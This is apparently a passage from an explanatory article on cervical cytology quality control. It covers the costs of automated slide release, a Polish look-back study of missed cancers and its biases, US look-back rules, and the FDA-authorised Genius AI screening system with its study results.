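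Kitchener and colleagues estimated that reading the "no further review" slides manually would cost about £2,500 for each extra case found. That is close to the £2,200 per cancer estimated earlier for DERM's second reader under version A, although many of the cervical cases were precancers. They concluded that unsupervised release deserved further consideration and would save staff time even if laboratories kept a rapid manual check. In July 2011, LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* reported that the NHS screening programme had approved it, citing an announcement by the British diagnostics company Source BioScience.

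### Looking back from a diagnosis

A look-back review starts with a patient who is known to be ill, so it finds serious errors with far less reading than random sampling. A Polish study, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, covered just over three million screening smears taken between 2010 and 2013. It identified 613 negative slides from women later diagnosed with invasive cancer, or 2.1 for every 10,000 negative results. A laboratory rereading negative slides at random would have to examine about 4,800 to find one such slide.

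In the United States, the diagnosis also triggers the look-back review automatically. A cervical screening laboratory has to do the review even if nobody suspects a mistake, whereas Utah changed its Doctronic pilot after critics objected.

However, a look-back is a poor way to judge the original reader because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. A reviewer who knows the patient has cancer will probably search her old slide more thoroughly and may treat a few ambiguous cells as an obvious warning.

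The Polish researchers tried to reduce this bias by mixing in 1,226 randomly selected slides, two for every suspected false negative. Three expert pathologists then judged the slides without knowing which were which. The random slides also show how readily the experts call a slide abnormal. If they called half of the slides from women with cancer abnormal, but also 10% of the random ones, some of their findings in the first group would probably be false alarms.

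Blinding could not reproduce normal working conditions. About 30% of the slides in the final analysis came from women with cancer, compared with about one in 4,800 negative slides in routine screening. Experts who know they are taking part in an audit will expect to find missed disease. They can determine whether abnormal cells were visible to somebody looking hard, but not whether a competent cytotechnologist screening 100 slides that day would have noticed them.

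Many slides were also unavailable, some because Polish laboratories refused or were unable to provide them. The final analysis included 374 of the 613 (61%). The missing slides were similar to the rest in most recorded features, but a laboratory that fears blame has a reason to withhold its worst errors. The American rule has a related gap because it covers only slides that the laboratory still has. The laboratory that makes a new diagnosis does not have to obtain a woman's earlier smears from another laboratory.

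American laboratories also carry out the look-back on their own work, and the rule doesn't require them to mix in other slides. Hindsight may make the reviewer more likely to report an error, while loyalty to colleagues may make them less likely to. The laboratory must tell the patient's doctor and amend the report only if it finds a significant error that affects her current care. A woman who is already being treated for the disease may therefore never learn that the laboratory missed it three years earlier.

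### What digital systems may do now

The American device database, AccessGUDID, still lists FocalPoint as commercially available (*BD FocalPoint*). The listing does not show how many laboratories let it release slides without human review.

In January 2024, the FDA authorised a newer system, Hologic's Genius, but gave it less independence. The system photographs the slide and uses a neural network to select cells for a person to examine. The FDA's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024) requires the reader to look through the entire gallery of selected cells before giving a result, and to examine the glass slide under a microscope if the diagnosis is uncertain. Hologic must keep the authorised version locked so that the system cannot continue learning from patients' slides.

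In Hologic's study, three teams at each of four laboratories read the slides with a microscope and later with Genius. The table covers 1,960 slides that were good enough to read.

| | Genius | Microscope alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for high-grade precancer or cancer | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| Specificity for the same | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| Sensitivity for cancer alone | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Specificity is the share of slides without the condition that readers correctly placed below that level. With Genius, readers found more high-grade disease but also raised more false alarms. One laboratory, where sensitivity rose from 54.4% to 83.8%, accounted for 60 of the net 64 extra correct readings. At another, sensitivity fell from 87.4% to 77.5%. A laboratory with good readers could therefore find less disease after adopting the system, so it should first compare both methods on its own slides.

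The study may also overstate how well Genius performs. Every team used the microscope first and Genius last, with at least two weeks between readings, so some readers may have remembered difficult slides. About 36% of the slides were abnormal, which gave readers much more reason to stay alert than they have in routine screening.

As in Manchester, readers may have missed disease that the machine showed them. In a separate test that included ten slides with high-grade precancer or cancer, cytotechnologists recognised at least one such cell in Genius's gallery in 99% of readings. Ten slides are too few to be conclusive, but the gap between this 99% and the main study's 81.5% suggests that human reading limits the result at least as much as the algorithm does.

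The 10% rule still applies to Genius slides that a cytotechnologist calls negative. The second reader should look at the whole slide as well as the gallery, because the gallery does not show abnormal cells that the algorithm left out.
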